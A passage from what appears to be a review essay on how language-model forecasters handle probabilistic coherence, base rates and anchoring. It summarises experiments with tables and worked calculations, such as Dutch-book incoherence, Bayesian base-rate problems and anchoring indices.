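*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows more clearly how large the contradictions are. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and asked about the next day's return. They divided returns into four ranges, which gave 14 possible questions, such as whether the return would fall in the lowest range, or whether it would fall in either of the middle two. They asked each question in a separate session.

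Andrews and Sarkar also measured incoherence as a sure profit, but they kept prices fixed and capped the total stake at one dollar. The result is the smallest number of points such that a forecaster could make its probabilities coherent without moving any of them by more than that. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 on an event and its negation, it is five points, because lowering each by five makes them add up to one. The average over 100 combinations of share and date ranged from 0.2 points for gpt-oss-120b to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

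gpt-oss-120b is the same model that, in Jhang's experiment, rated conjunctions almost ten points above their less likely part when each question went in a separate call. Its coherence therefore depends heavily on the task. One possible reason is that the table of returns gives every session the same days to count, while a character sketch offers nothing to count. In support of this, Andrews and Sarkar found that supplying the frequencies ready-made improved coherence and that adding a news headline damaged it. However, telling the model to count the days itself and then apply judgement also made it less coherent. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

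Putting all 14 questions in one query nearly eliminated gpt-oss-120b's incoherence, as asking questions together had in Filbry's experiment. The remaining incoherence was about what rounding would produce. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that most models did very well when the check covered the listed outcomes of a single event, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 and above $220,000. These models can evidently apply the rules of probability when related questions appear together. Separate conversations have no shared record to which the models can apply those rules, and Filbry and colleagues suggest that systems should keep an explicit record.

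### Making the forecasts agree

A forecasting system could also answer each question separately and reconcile the answers afterwards. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They started with GPT-5.1 with web search and tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones: the opposite event, a chain of broader and narrower events, and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. Including the original, each group had about seven questions. The researchers checked 150 of the relationships by hand and found no mistakes, so badly written questions can't explain much of the results.

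GPT-5.1 answered each question separately, and its answers were often inconsistent. The total of its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points, and the total for a full set of alternatives by about 47 points (both figures are root-mean-square differences).

Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6, to revise the forecasts. For each set, the model was given all the questions, GPT-5.1's probabilities and the reasoning behind them. Training rewarded it for accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. The violations fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

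The table compares this method with alternatives. The last two columns show the change in violations of rules requiring probabilities to add up to 100% and the rule that a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one.

| Method | Brier score | Adding up to 100% | Narrower and broader events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model reads the reasoning for all related questions | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
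| Same, trained without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Second model reads ten runs of the same question instead | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent values (projection) | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Second model sees the probabilities but not the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile the probabilities, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

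The method was meant to improve both accuracy and consistency, and only the full version achieved large gains in both. But consistency contributed little to the gain in accuracy. Removing the reward for consistency made no significant difference to the Brier score, and neither did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same one. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. The second model apparently became more accurate by reading several lines of argument and weighing them, which it could do without related questions. Its lead over a plain average of ten runs could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

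Projection replaces the forecasts with the closest set that obeys the rules. It turns 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation into 0.45 and 0.55. The total squared error of the two forecasts then falls whatever happens:

- the event happens: from 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 to 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605
- the event does not happen: from 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 to 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405

For any set of related forecasts, projection can never increase the total squared error. But the guaranteed gain in this example is tiny, and individual forecasts can get worse. If the event happens, the squared error on the first question rises from 0.25 to 0.3025. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, projection makes the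 first forecast, which was correct, wrong by 5 points and only cuts the error in the second from 20 points to 15.

Averaging the forecasts from two opposite wordings is a poor remedy when one wording reliably produces worse forecasts. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites, although consistent forecasts for an event and its opposite would earn the same score. This may also be why the negation patch made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulations where language models play people with opinions. Describing a claim as true and as false produced incompatible probabilities, and the gap was larger than between paraphrases. Forcing the two probabilities to add up to one could beat the average of the two wordings but still do worse than the better wording alone.

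The last row of the table shows that perfect consistency can come with lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 received the questions, the first-round probabilities and the rules, and was told to use its own judgement about the events. Its answers followed every rule, but it had neither the search results nor the reasoning behind the first forecasts, so it probably replaced informed estimates with less informed ones. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the reasoning and had it revise the forecast for each question separately, the Brier score improved by 5.8%, but violations of the rule on narrower and broader events fell by only 2%.

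### Why coherent forecasts can all be wrong

Training a model for accuracy improves its coherence more than enforcing coherence improves its accuracy. The second model in Yuan's experiment roughly halved the violations of the rules on adding up, though it was not rewarded for doing so. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training a forecaster on the outcomes of events also reduced its violations on Paleka's checks. The 15 models that answered the questions about shares ranked similarly on coherence and accuracy (a correlation of 0.91), although some may have seen the actual returns in training.

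The true probabilities obey every rule of probability, so forecasts that are close to all of them can't break the rules by much. But forecasts can obey the rules and still be inaccurate, because countless sets of probabilities obey them and most are far from the truth. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are useless, even though no bettor can construct a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss) against them.

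A more ordinary mistake can have the same effect. Suppose an assistant wrongly believes that a government has a majority. It gives a bill a 90% chance of passing parliament, an 85% chance of passing and being signed, and a 10% chance of failing in parliament. These forecasts pass every check that applies to them because they all rest on the same mistaken belief. If the bill's real chance of passing parliament is 5%, each forecast is wrong by at least 80 points.

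Consistency checks can miss a human error that a model has inherited if the error affects related answers in the same way. Most of the doctors in Eddy's survey put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram near 75%. A doctor who also put the chance of no cancer at 25% would pass the negation check, because the two add up to 100%. The error shows up only when someone compares the 75% answer with the 1% of women in the screening programme who have the disease.

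## Base rates that are given and base rates that must be found

The mammogram question in Eddy's survey gave doctors the base rate, stating that 1% of the women had cancer. Forecasters are rarely given a base rate. Someone who wants to know whether a government will survive a confidence vote must decide which past votes to count and then find out how they ended. A model could do the arithmetic of the mammogram problem perfectly and still choose bad comparisons for a real event, so success at one task is weak evidence about the other.

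### When the question states the base rate

Jhang's study includes a direct test of the arithmetic. In one version of the problem, 1% of people have a certain characteristic. A test is positive for 90% of those who have it (the hit rate) and for 10% of those who do not (the false-alarm rate). The model estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive result has the characteristic. The calculation is the same as in the mammogram problem:

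(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 8.3%

The rule is simpler in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A positive result multiplies the odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 90/10 = 9. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 1 to 11, which is again a probability of 8.3%.

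Jhang repeated each problem with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% to see whether the answers moved as far as they should. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), multiplying by 9 becomes adding a constant:

log-odds of the answer = log-odds of the base rate + ln 9

When the base rate rises by one unit of log-odds, the answer should therefore rise by one unit too, which is a slope of 1 on a graph. A slope of 0 means the base rate had no influence on the answers, and a slope of 0.5 means it had half the influence it should have had.

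| Base rate | Correct answer | Answer that repeats the hit rate | Answer that repeats the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 90% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 79.4% | 90% | 30% |
| Slope | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows why the slope alone is not enough. Someone who ignores the test result and repeats the base rate gets a perfect slope but is wrong by 32 points on average, so Jhang also measured the size of the errors.

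In trial runs, each of the six model configurations gave 48 single-number answers, and every answer was within one percentage point of the correct one. That left almost no base-rate neglect to detect, so Jhang dropped the planned significance tests and only described the results of the main round. In that round, the average slopes were within 0.002 of 1. Even Qwen3-8B did this well, despite its large conjunction errors. Natural frequencies, which help people, made no difference because the models already answered correctly when given percentages.

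Models may not solve these problems by counting cases, the method that helps people. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, gave reasoning models a children's puzzle about a hidden card, which is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat says that the card is not there. It lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it is not. In 100 cases, the card would be next to the cat in 90, and the cat would falsely deny it in 18 of those. The card would be elsewhere in the other 10, and the cat would truthfully say so in 9. The card is therefore next to the cat in 18 of the 27 denials. The models favoured formulas. They did not count cases like this unprompted, and did so inconsistently when Araya told them to.

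Models did much worse when the numbers were part of a story. In a follow-up, Jhang wrote eight short narratives containing a base rate, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and asked five models for a single estimate.

| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | yes | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 26B | no | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 16 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | no | 24 |
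| Qwen3-8B | no | 26 |

These averages cover five answer scales, including unusual ones such as 0 to 13. The unusual scales do not explain the errors, because Qwen3-8B was wrong by 37 points even on the ordinary scale from 0 to 100. Small size does not explain them either, since Nemotron is about as large as gpt-oss-120b and did almost as badly as Qwen3-8B. Of these models, only gpt-oss-120b reasoned before answering.

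The answer instructions may have contributed along with the story format. The original problems asked for the answer on the last line, which left space to work through the problem first, whereas the follow-up asked for a direct estimate. In a later experiment with four models, asking them to work through the arithmetic cut the average error on Bayesian problems from 5.1 points to 0.8.

When Qwen3-8B answered the stories in percentages, 14 of its 32 answers matched one of the three percentages in the text. Some of these answers may have repeated the hit rate, which would be pure base-rate neglect and close to what Eddy's doctors did, but some may have repeated the base rate, which is the opposite mistake. The models failed to combine the numbers, but these results do not show that they underweighted the base rate.

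### Judging by resemblance

*Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024) reports a clear case of base-rate neglect in a version of Kahneman and Tversky's problem about engineers and lawyers. Li and Rui told models that psychologists had written descriptions of 100 professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, or the reverse. The model then read a description of one of them, Jason, and gave the probability that he was a computer scientist. The description is equally strong evidence in both versions, so the odds should differ by a factor of 9 (75/25 divided by 25/75).

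When the description fitted neither field, four of the six models passed this test almost perfectly. GPT-4o, for example, answered 75% and 25%. When the description fitted a computer scientist, GPT-4o answered 78% and 74%, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.25, a slope of about 0.1. In the original experiment and its replications, people's odds for a similar description differed by a factor of about 2 when the correct factor was 5.4, a slope of about 0.4. GPT-4o therefore gave the base rate even less weight than people did.

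The models could do the calculation, since replacing "probability" with "posterior probability" in the question was enough to make them apply Bayes' rule. Li and Rui concluded that the models used Bayes' rule for questions that looked like statistics exercises and resemblance for other questions. All six models are now obsolete. Jhang's newer results do not show that the problem has gone away, because those questions always stated the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, while Jason's description has no numbers attached.

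Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, also used evidence without numbers. They told each model about a man and a woman at the same hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, was told that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. It also estimated how many male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery, and the researchers used its estimates to calculate the answer they implied. Across 420 conversations each, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came about as close to the implied answers as 294 people had in a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues.

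However, this task is a poor test of whether models use base rates. In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If nurses never operate, the person who operated must be the doctor, regardless of how many doctors are men.

More surprisingly, when Vitali and Banaji asked the models to judge the competence and morality of a person who had given the same statistically sound answer, the models judged that person even more harshly than people had in the 2019 experiment. People had often called someone "sexist" for thinking the man more likely to be the surgeon. The harsh judgments did not change the models' own estimates, so this is not base-rate neglect. It may not be inconsistent either, because one can accept a statistic and still object to applying it to an individual. But a user who asks a model to review someone else's forecast about people might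 get a harsher verdict than the reasoning deserves.

### One event, several reference classes

In their final test, Li and Rui supplied no base rates. They described a graduate student called Adam, who resembled a student of agriculture or veterinary science, and asked how likely he was to be in that field. When they asked GPT-4o separately what share of graduate students were in the field, it gave a figure of 2% to 4%, but it used figures between 10% and 30% when working out Adam's probability. An error that large in the base rate makes the final probability wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

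At least there is a correct figure for graduate students. A real event can belong to several reference classes with different base rates. Suppose a prime minister faces a no-confidence vote after a coalition partner has left the government. A forecaster has records of 200 earlier votes in many countries:

- In all 200 votes, the government lost 16 times (8%).
- In the 20 votes that followed the departure of a coalition partner, it lost 12 times (60%).
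- In the 30 votes in this country, it lost once (3%).

The 8% and 60% figures are consistent, because the 20 votes are among the 200 and Bayes' rule converts one figure into the other. A partner had left before 12 of the 16 defeats (75%) but before only 8 of the 184 survivals (4.3%). A departure therefore multiplies the odds of defeat by about 17, from 16 to 184 up to 12 to 8, which is a probability of 60%. Starting from the narrower class gives the same answer as starting from the broader one and updating on the departure.

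The figures of 60% and 3% conflict. The coming vote belongs to both classes, but if no earlier vote in this country followed a partner's departure, there is no record of what happens when both conditions hold. The forecaster then has to judge why the country's governments survive. The 3% figure may be close to the truth if the constitution makes governments hard to remove, but 60% is the better guide if they survived only because their coalitions had never broken up. If the government falls, a forecast of 60% earns a Brier score of 0.16 and a forecast of 3% earns 0.94. Either forecaster could be badly wrong without having neglected base rates.

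A forecasting system built by Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, moved between reference classes while working on a single question. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, and the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display "Gulf of America" before July. One run went as follows:

| Stage | Forecast | Main consideration |
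|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | No information |
| After the first search | 5% | Attempts to rename places usually fail |
| After the second step | 65% | The order is official and Google Maps has changed its label |
| Final forecast | 28% | Websites with static maps take one to three years to update |

The website did not make the change in time. Each consideration points to a different set of past cases: attempts to rename places, mapmakers' responses to official orders, and updates to old websites. Even the final forecast did not follow from its reference class, since an update that takes at least a year has almost no chance of happening within about five months. The other four runs missed the point about static maps, so the average of all five, 57%, gave little weight to the most useful comparison.

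### Giving a forecasting system the base rate

Developers can also look up base rates themselves and include them in the prompt. Murphy did this in a test on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. Half came from prediction markets, and the system received the market price for those. The other half were about data series, such as whether a share price would have risen by a later date. For those, the system received the base rate for that data source and type of question.

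These base rates had a negligible effect on the system's accuracy, although they were respectable forecasts on their own. Murphy built a baseline that used no language model and submitted either the base rate or the market price. On the data questions, this baseline scored 58.3 on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. Murphy's system beat the baseline by 4.5 points. Cassi's system scored 1.3 points above the baseline and Foresight-32B, another specialised system, scored 2.3 points below it, but both differences could be due to chance.

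Murphy's system could look up the history of the particular series, which gives a narrower reference class than the average for all questions of that type. Once a forecaster knows how one share has behaved, the average for all shares adds little, so the negligible effect is not evidence that the system neglects base rates. Market prices, by contrast, substantially improved the forecasts. A price can reflect what many traders know, so it is harder to replace with a search.

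Murphy also tested whether applying Bayes' rule explicitly would improve the forecasts. For each batch of search results, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical if it were not. The first rating divided by the second replaced the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Murphy added 0.5 to each rating to avoid dividing by zero, so ratings of 8 and 4 multiply the odds by 8.5/4.5, or about 1.9, which raises a 50% forecast to 65%.

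Search results often repeat the same news, so multiplying all the ratios counts some evidence several times. Murphy reduced this problem by giving each ratio less weight. The best version used 35% of the full weight, which turns the 65% in the example into about 56%. On 80 questions with the same evidence, this version scored 65.7 on the index, better than the starting probabilities (63.1) but worse than the system's own informal updates (70.4). Bayes' rule gives the right answer when its inputs are right, as in Jhang's problems, but here the inputs were rough guesses.

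### Forecasts that score worse than the base rate

Researchers can also compare a model with a forecaster who gives the same probability every time. If 40% of the questions resolve "yes", always answering 40% earns a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Nel (2025) made this comparison in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, testing five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the constant forecast, and Nel described the other four as worse than uninformed guessing.

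The answers suggest a less interesting explanation. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that answers "no" should give a number below 50%.

| Model | "No" answers | Confidence in "yes" below 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 |
| Kimi K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 |
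| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but only once gave "yes" a probability below 50%. It was probably reporting confidence in its own answer, so "95%" after a "no" meant it was 95% sure the event would not happen. The scoring treated this as a 95% chance that the event would happen, which gave a correct "no" a squared error of 0.9025 instead of 0.0025. The results for numbers above 90% fit this explanation, since GPT-5.2's yes-or-no answer was right about 72% of the time but the event happened only about 34% of the time.

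The other three models that lost to the constant forecast show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, while Claude's two counts nearly agree. Nel's result is therefore not good evidence that the models neglected base rates, but they do seem to have been overconfident. GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80%, and it was right 65% of the time.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), a larger and more recent comparison, asked six models only for a probability on each of 3,000 Polymarket questions, without web search. On the half that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, a constant forecast scored about 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, Qwen2.5 32B matched the constant forecast, and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B was significantly worse at 0.234. Three of the Claude models had training data from after June 2025, which might have included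 some of the outcomes. But Claude Opus 4.1, whose data apparently ended in March 2025, had the best score, so leaked outcomes are unlikely to explain the Claude models' advantage over the constant forecast.

The gain over the constant forecast is modest, but the comparison unfairly favors the constant. Li and colleagues calculated it from the outcomes of the same questions, which no forecaster could have known exactly at the time. A model that gives full weight to its own estimate of the base rate can still do worse than the constant if it misjudges how often Polymarket questions resolve "yes".

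### Which failures are neglect

To demonstrate base-rate neglect, a researcher has to know which base rate the model had and how far that rate should have moved the answer. The experiment with Jason meets both conditions, and GPT-4o's slope of 0.1 counts as base-rate neglect. Studies of real events usually meet neither, so similar errors in them can have other causes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models, tested on 568 resolved questions, overestimated the probability of events on average. When their forecasts were about 50%, the events usually happened less than half the time. Human forecasters are often advised to lean towards the status quo, and a model that followed this advice too closely would make the opposite error and underestimate change. The models' Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus community.

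Neglect could produce this pattern. Questions on forecasting sites tend to resolve "no", as 60% of Nel's did, and a model that gave this too little weight would predict too many events. But a model could make the same error if it had the correct base rate and misinterpreted the news, or if it had little information and stayed near 50%. The average error does not distinguish between these causes. A better test would state a base rate in the question and vary only that, as Li and Rui did with Jason.

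*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a more extreme overestimate. A model gave the probability that it could solve each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average answer was 62%, and it never went below 50%. It solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas always answering 10% would have scored about 0.09.

The model was better at ranking the conjectures than at judging how many it could solve. In about 71% of random pairs of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, it had given the solved one the higher probability. But it solved only 5% of the 42 conjectures it rated between 50% and 59%, and three of the eight it rated between 80% and 89%. It needed a much lower starting point, which a record of earlier attempts at similar problems could have supplied. Answering 62% despite having such a record would be base-rate neglect,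 but if the model had no record, the base rate was missing and needs to be collected.

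## Anchoring, and when it is right to move towards a number

Suppose a forecaster who would have answered 40% sees that a prediction market puts the event at 20%, and answers 30% instead. The move is probably sensible, because the price reflects what other people know. The same move would be a mistake if the 20 had come from a wheel of fortune. Only the second case is anchoring, which means being pulled towards an uninformative number. Researchers testing for anchoring therefore have to establish where the number came from as well as how far the estimate moved.

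Many experiments on language models don't make clear where the anchor came from. If a user asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asks how many it has, a sensible listener might assume that the user picked a number near the truth. Participants in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment had no reason to assume this, because they watched the number come from the spin of a wheel.

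### Measuring the pull

Psychologists usually measure anchoring with the anchoring index, which divides the difference between the estimates people give after a high and a low anchor by the difference between the anchors. In the United Nations experiment, anchors 55 points apart produced median estimates 20 points apart, so the index is 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range for people.

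Jhang uses a version based on natural logarithms:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose the true value is 100 and the anchors are 150 and 67, which are the truth multiplied and divided by 1.5. A model answers 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one:

(ln 110 − ln 95) / (ln 150 − ln 67) ≈ 0.147 / 0.806 ≈ 0.18

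With logarithms, an estimate that is 1.5 times too high counts as far from the truth as one that is 1.5 times too low. The index also has a simple interpretation. Suppose the model would have answered E without a hint, and its answer mixes E with the anchor, giving the anchor a weight of w:

ln(answer) = (1 − w) × ln(E) + w × ln(anchor)

Subtracting the low-anchor answer from the high-anchor answer removes E, so the index equals w. In the example, the anchor received 18% of the weight. A random number should receive no weight, but a number from a good source might deserve most of it, so the same index can indicate bias in one experiment and good judgement in another.

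### Chat models and reasoning models

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) tested how hints affected the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now obsolete. The stronger models still moved towards the hints when told to reason step by step or to ignore them. Some movement may have been reasonable at first, because the hints were presented as facts or expert opinions, but not once the prompt told the model to ignore them.

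Huang and colleagues compared 11 models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions that they drafted with a language model and checked by hand. Sixty questions follow the two-step pattern of the fjord example. The other 40 begin with an unrelated statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. The researchers asked each question 100 times per condition. They counted a two-step question as anchored if the difference between conditions was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. They counted a question with an unrelated number as anchored if the answer changed by more than 20% on average. The table shows seven of the models.

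| Model | Anchored, two-step questions | Anchored, unrelated number | Anchored, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

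The two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates, but their lead over GPT-4o was small, and they also differ from the other models in size and training. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated price negotiations in which the seller tried to anchor the buyer. Reasoning models were again less affected. However, a buyer can learn something about what the seller wants from an opening price, so moving towards it is not clearly an error.

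The percentages in the table are better for ranking models than for measuring anchoring. Jhang reviewed the 60 two-step questions for a later experiment and found that 19 had no factual answer, because they concerned things like personal preferences, bargaining or pay. A suggested figure may be a reasonable guide on such questions. The measures also ignore direction, so a model that consistently moved away from the number could count as anchored. These features inflate the rates, but the threshold of 0.4 lowers them, since a model with an index of 0.3 on every two-step question would have a rate of zero.

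Most of the remedies that Huang and colleagues tried on two small models failed. Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate was 34.7% with no remedy, 36.8% with an instruction to think carefully, and 50.5% with background knowledge added to the prompt. The rate fell to 24.7% when the model had to set out a standard for its answer and then reconsider. The same method didn't help Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate was 40.0% without it and 40.8% with it.

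### Looking inside the models

Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the model the anchor takes effect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. They ran the model normally, ran it again with part of its processing corrupted, and then restored the original internal values at one layer and one word at a time. If restoring a value brings back the original answer, that layer and word matter to the result. The words of the hint mattered only before the middle layers. The researchers concluded that anchoring happens early, as the model combines neighbouring words into units of meaning, and that later reasoning can weaken it.

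This explanation fits the lower rates of reasoning models, but the tracing covered only ten questions on one small model that does not reason before answering. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) goes further and ranks individual components and the connections between them. Neither approach shows whether a model learned anchoring from people, because a habit learned from people and a side effect of how models process text could both act in early layers.

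Researchers can also measure the probabilities from which a model selects its written answer. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, did this with six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. The questions resembled those in the United Nations experiment, with pairs of anchors 55 points apart. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability the model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, then averaged the answers, weighted by those probabilities.

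This method can detect a shift that doesn't change the most likely answer. Suppose that after a low anchor, a model has a 60% chance of writing "30%" and a 40% chance of writing "20%". After a high anchor, it has a 60% chance of writing "30%" and a 40% chance of writing "40%". The most likely answer is 30% both times, but the average rises from 26% to 34%.

The averages mostly moved towards the anchor, by amounts that varied widely between models. Valencia-Clavijo then removed parts of the prompt in every possible combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. A larger shift in the average did not always come with a larger contribution from the anchor, so the shift alone does not reliably show what caused it. All six models are far weaker than anything people now use for forecasting.

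### The same number from two sources

Jhang's experiment comes closest to separating anchoring from learning, because it attributes the same number to different sources. The six model configurations from the conjunction tests answered 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. In one condition, Jhang told the models that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. In another, Jhang told them it came from a reliable reference source. The number was always the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5.

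Jhang defines selectivity as the index for the reliable source minus the index for random numbers. A model with an index of 0.6 for the reliable source and 0.1 for random numbers has a selectivity of 0.5. A model with an index of 0.6 for both has a selectivity of 0, because it moves just as far towards a number whatever its source. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

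When the anchors were random numbers, the average index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b, and 0.946 for Qwen3-8B. An index of 0.039 means that the model's estimates after the high and low anchors differed by about 3%, although the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one. An index of 0.946 means that the higher estimate was about 2.15 times the lower one. If the true value was 100, Qwen3-8B would typically have answered about 147 after the high anchor and 68 after the low one. It nearly repeated numbers that were labelled random in the prompt, so it could hardly have given more weight to a reliable source.

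The answer format changed anchoring considerably, but in opposite directions for the two models. When they gave five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell to 0.338, while gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.197.

### Models that already know the answer

A model that knows the answer cannot show anchoring. If it has learned that a tower is 330 metres tall, it will answer 330 after either a high or a low anchor, and its anchoring index will be zero. A low index can therefore mean either that the model resists irrelevant numbers or that the question was too easy. A model that knows the answer would also be right to ignore Jhang's "reliable" source, which was always wrong by a factor of 1.5.

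Jhang screened for this problem in trial runs and dropped the significance tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which could recall too many of the answers. The low index for GPT-6.1 Sol is therefore weak evidence that it resists anchors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b passed the screening, and neither showed a statistically reliable shift towards random numbers. That is somewhat better evidence of resistance, though a test on 50 questions could miss a small effect.

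*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows that a model's knowledge can almost completely determine how far an anchor moves its answer. Bose asked gpt-oss-120b general-knowledge questions and questions about invented things, such as a commodity that does not exist. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities. Telling the model that it was in an anchoring study made almost no difference.

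Bose points out that an index near 1 may be rational, even though it looks like extreme anchoring, because nobody can know the price of an invented commodity and the number in the prompt is the only clue to it. In 3% to 4% of the answers about invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many times larger.

People usually fall between these extremes, because they know something about most questions but not enough to be sure. Bose did not test such questions, but an experiment by Owusu and Feldman, described in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, is relevant to them. Models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if they were wrong, and were susceptible when they lacked confidence, even if they were accurate. A model's resistance apparently depends on how strongly it favours its current answer.

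Forecasting questions are therefore a harder test than general knowledge. Nobody knows yet whether a government will fall next year, so a model can't resist an anchor by recalling the answer. A near-zero anchoring index on a question about a tower's height therefore tells us little about forecasts. There is little direct evidence on how anchors affect probability estimates. In a pilot with four problems per condition, Jhang found that irrelevant high and low numbers moved GPT-4o-mini's probabilities about three points apart when it gave five weighted estimates. Those problems had calculable answers, unlike real forecasts.

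### Crowd forecasts and market prices in the prompt

Forecasting assistants are much more likely to see a market price, the median of a group of forecasters, or another model's estimate than a random number. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast on questions from a forecasting tournament. Seeing it improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%. The models were right to move towards the median, but they would have been more accurate still if they had always moved exactly halfway, by averaging their original forecast with it.

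More recent systems also gain a great deal from crowd estimates. In Dominus's analysis, seeing the market price greatly improved the scores of ForecastBench's plain models, but the unchanged price would have scored higher still, so the models' changes made it less accurate on average. The scores do not show whether the models repeated the price on most questions and strayed badly on a few, or adjusted it slightly in the wrong direction on all of them.

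When a system passes estimates from one model to another, an earlier number can also influence a later one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models as graders. Seven of them gave lower grades when the prompt included information about an earlier assessment. The prompt also presented the work as a revision, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the earlier score. An earlier score can be useful evidence, but a second opinion is less useful if it depends on the first.

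### Telling copying from weighing

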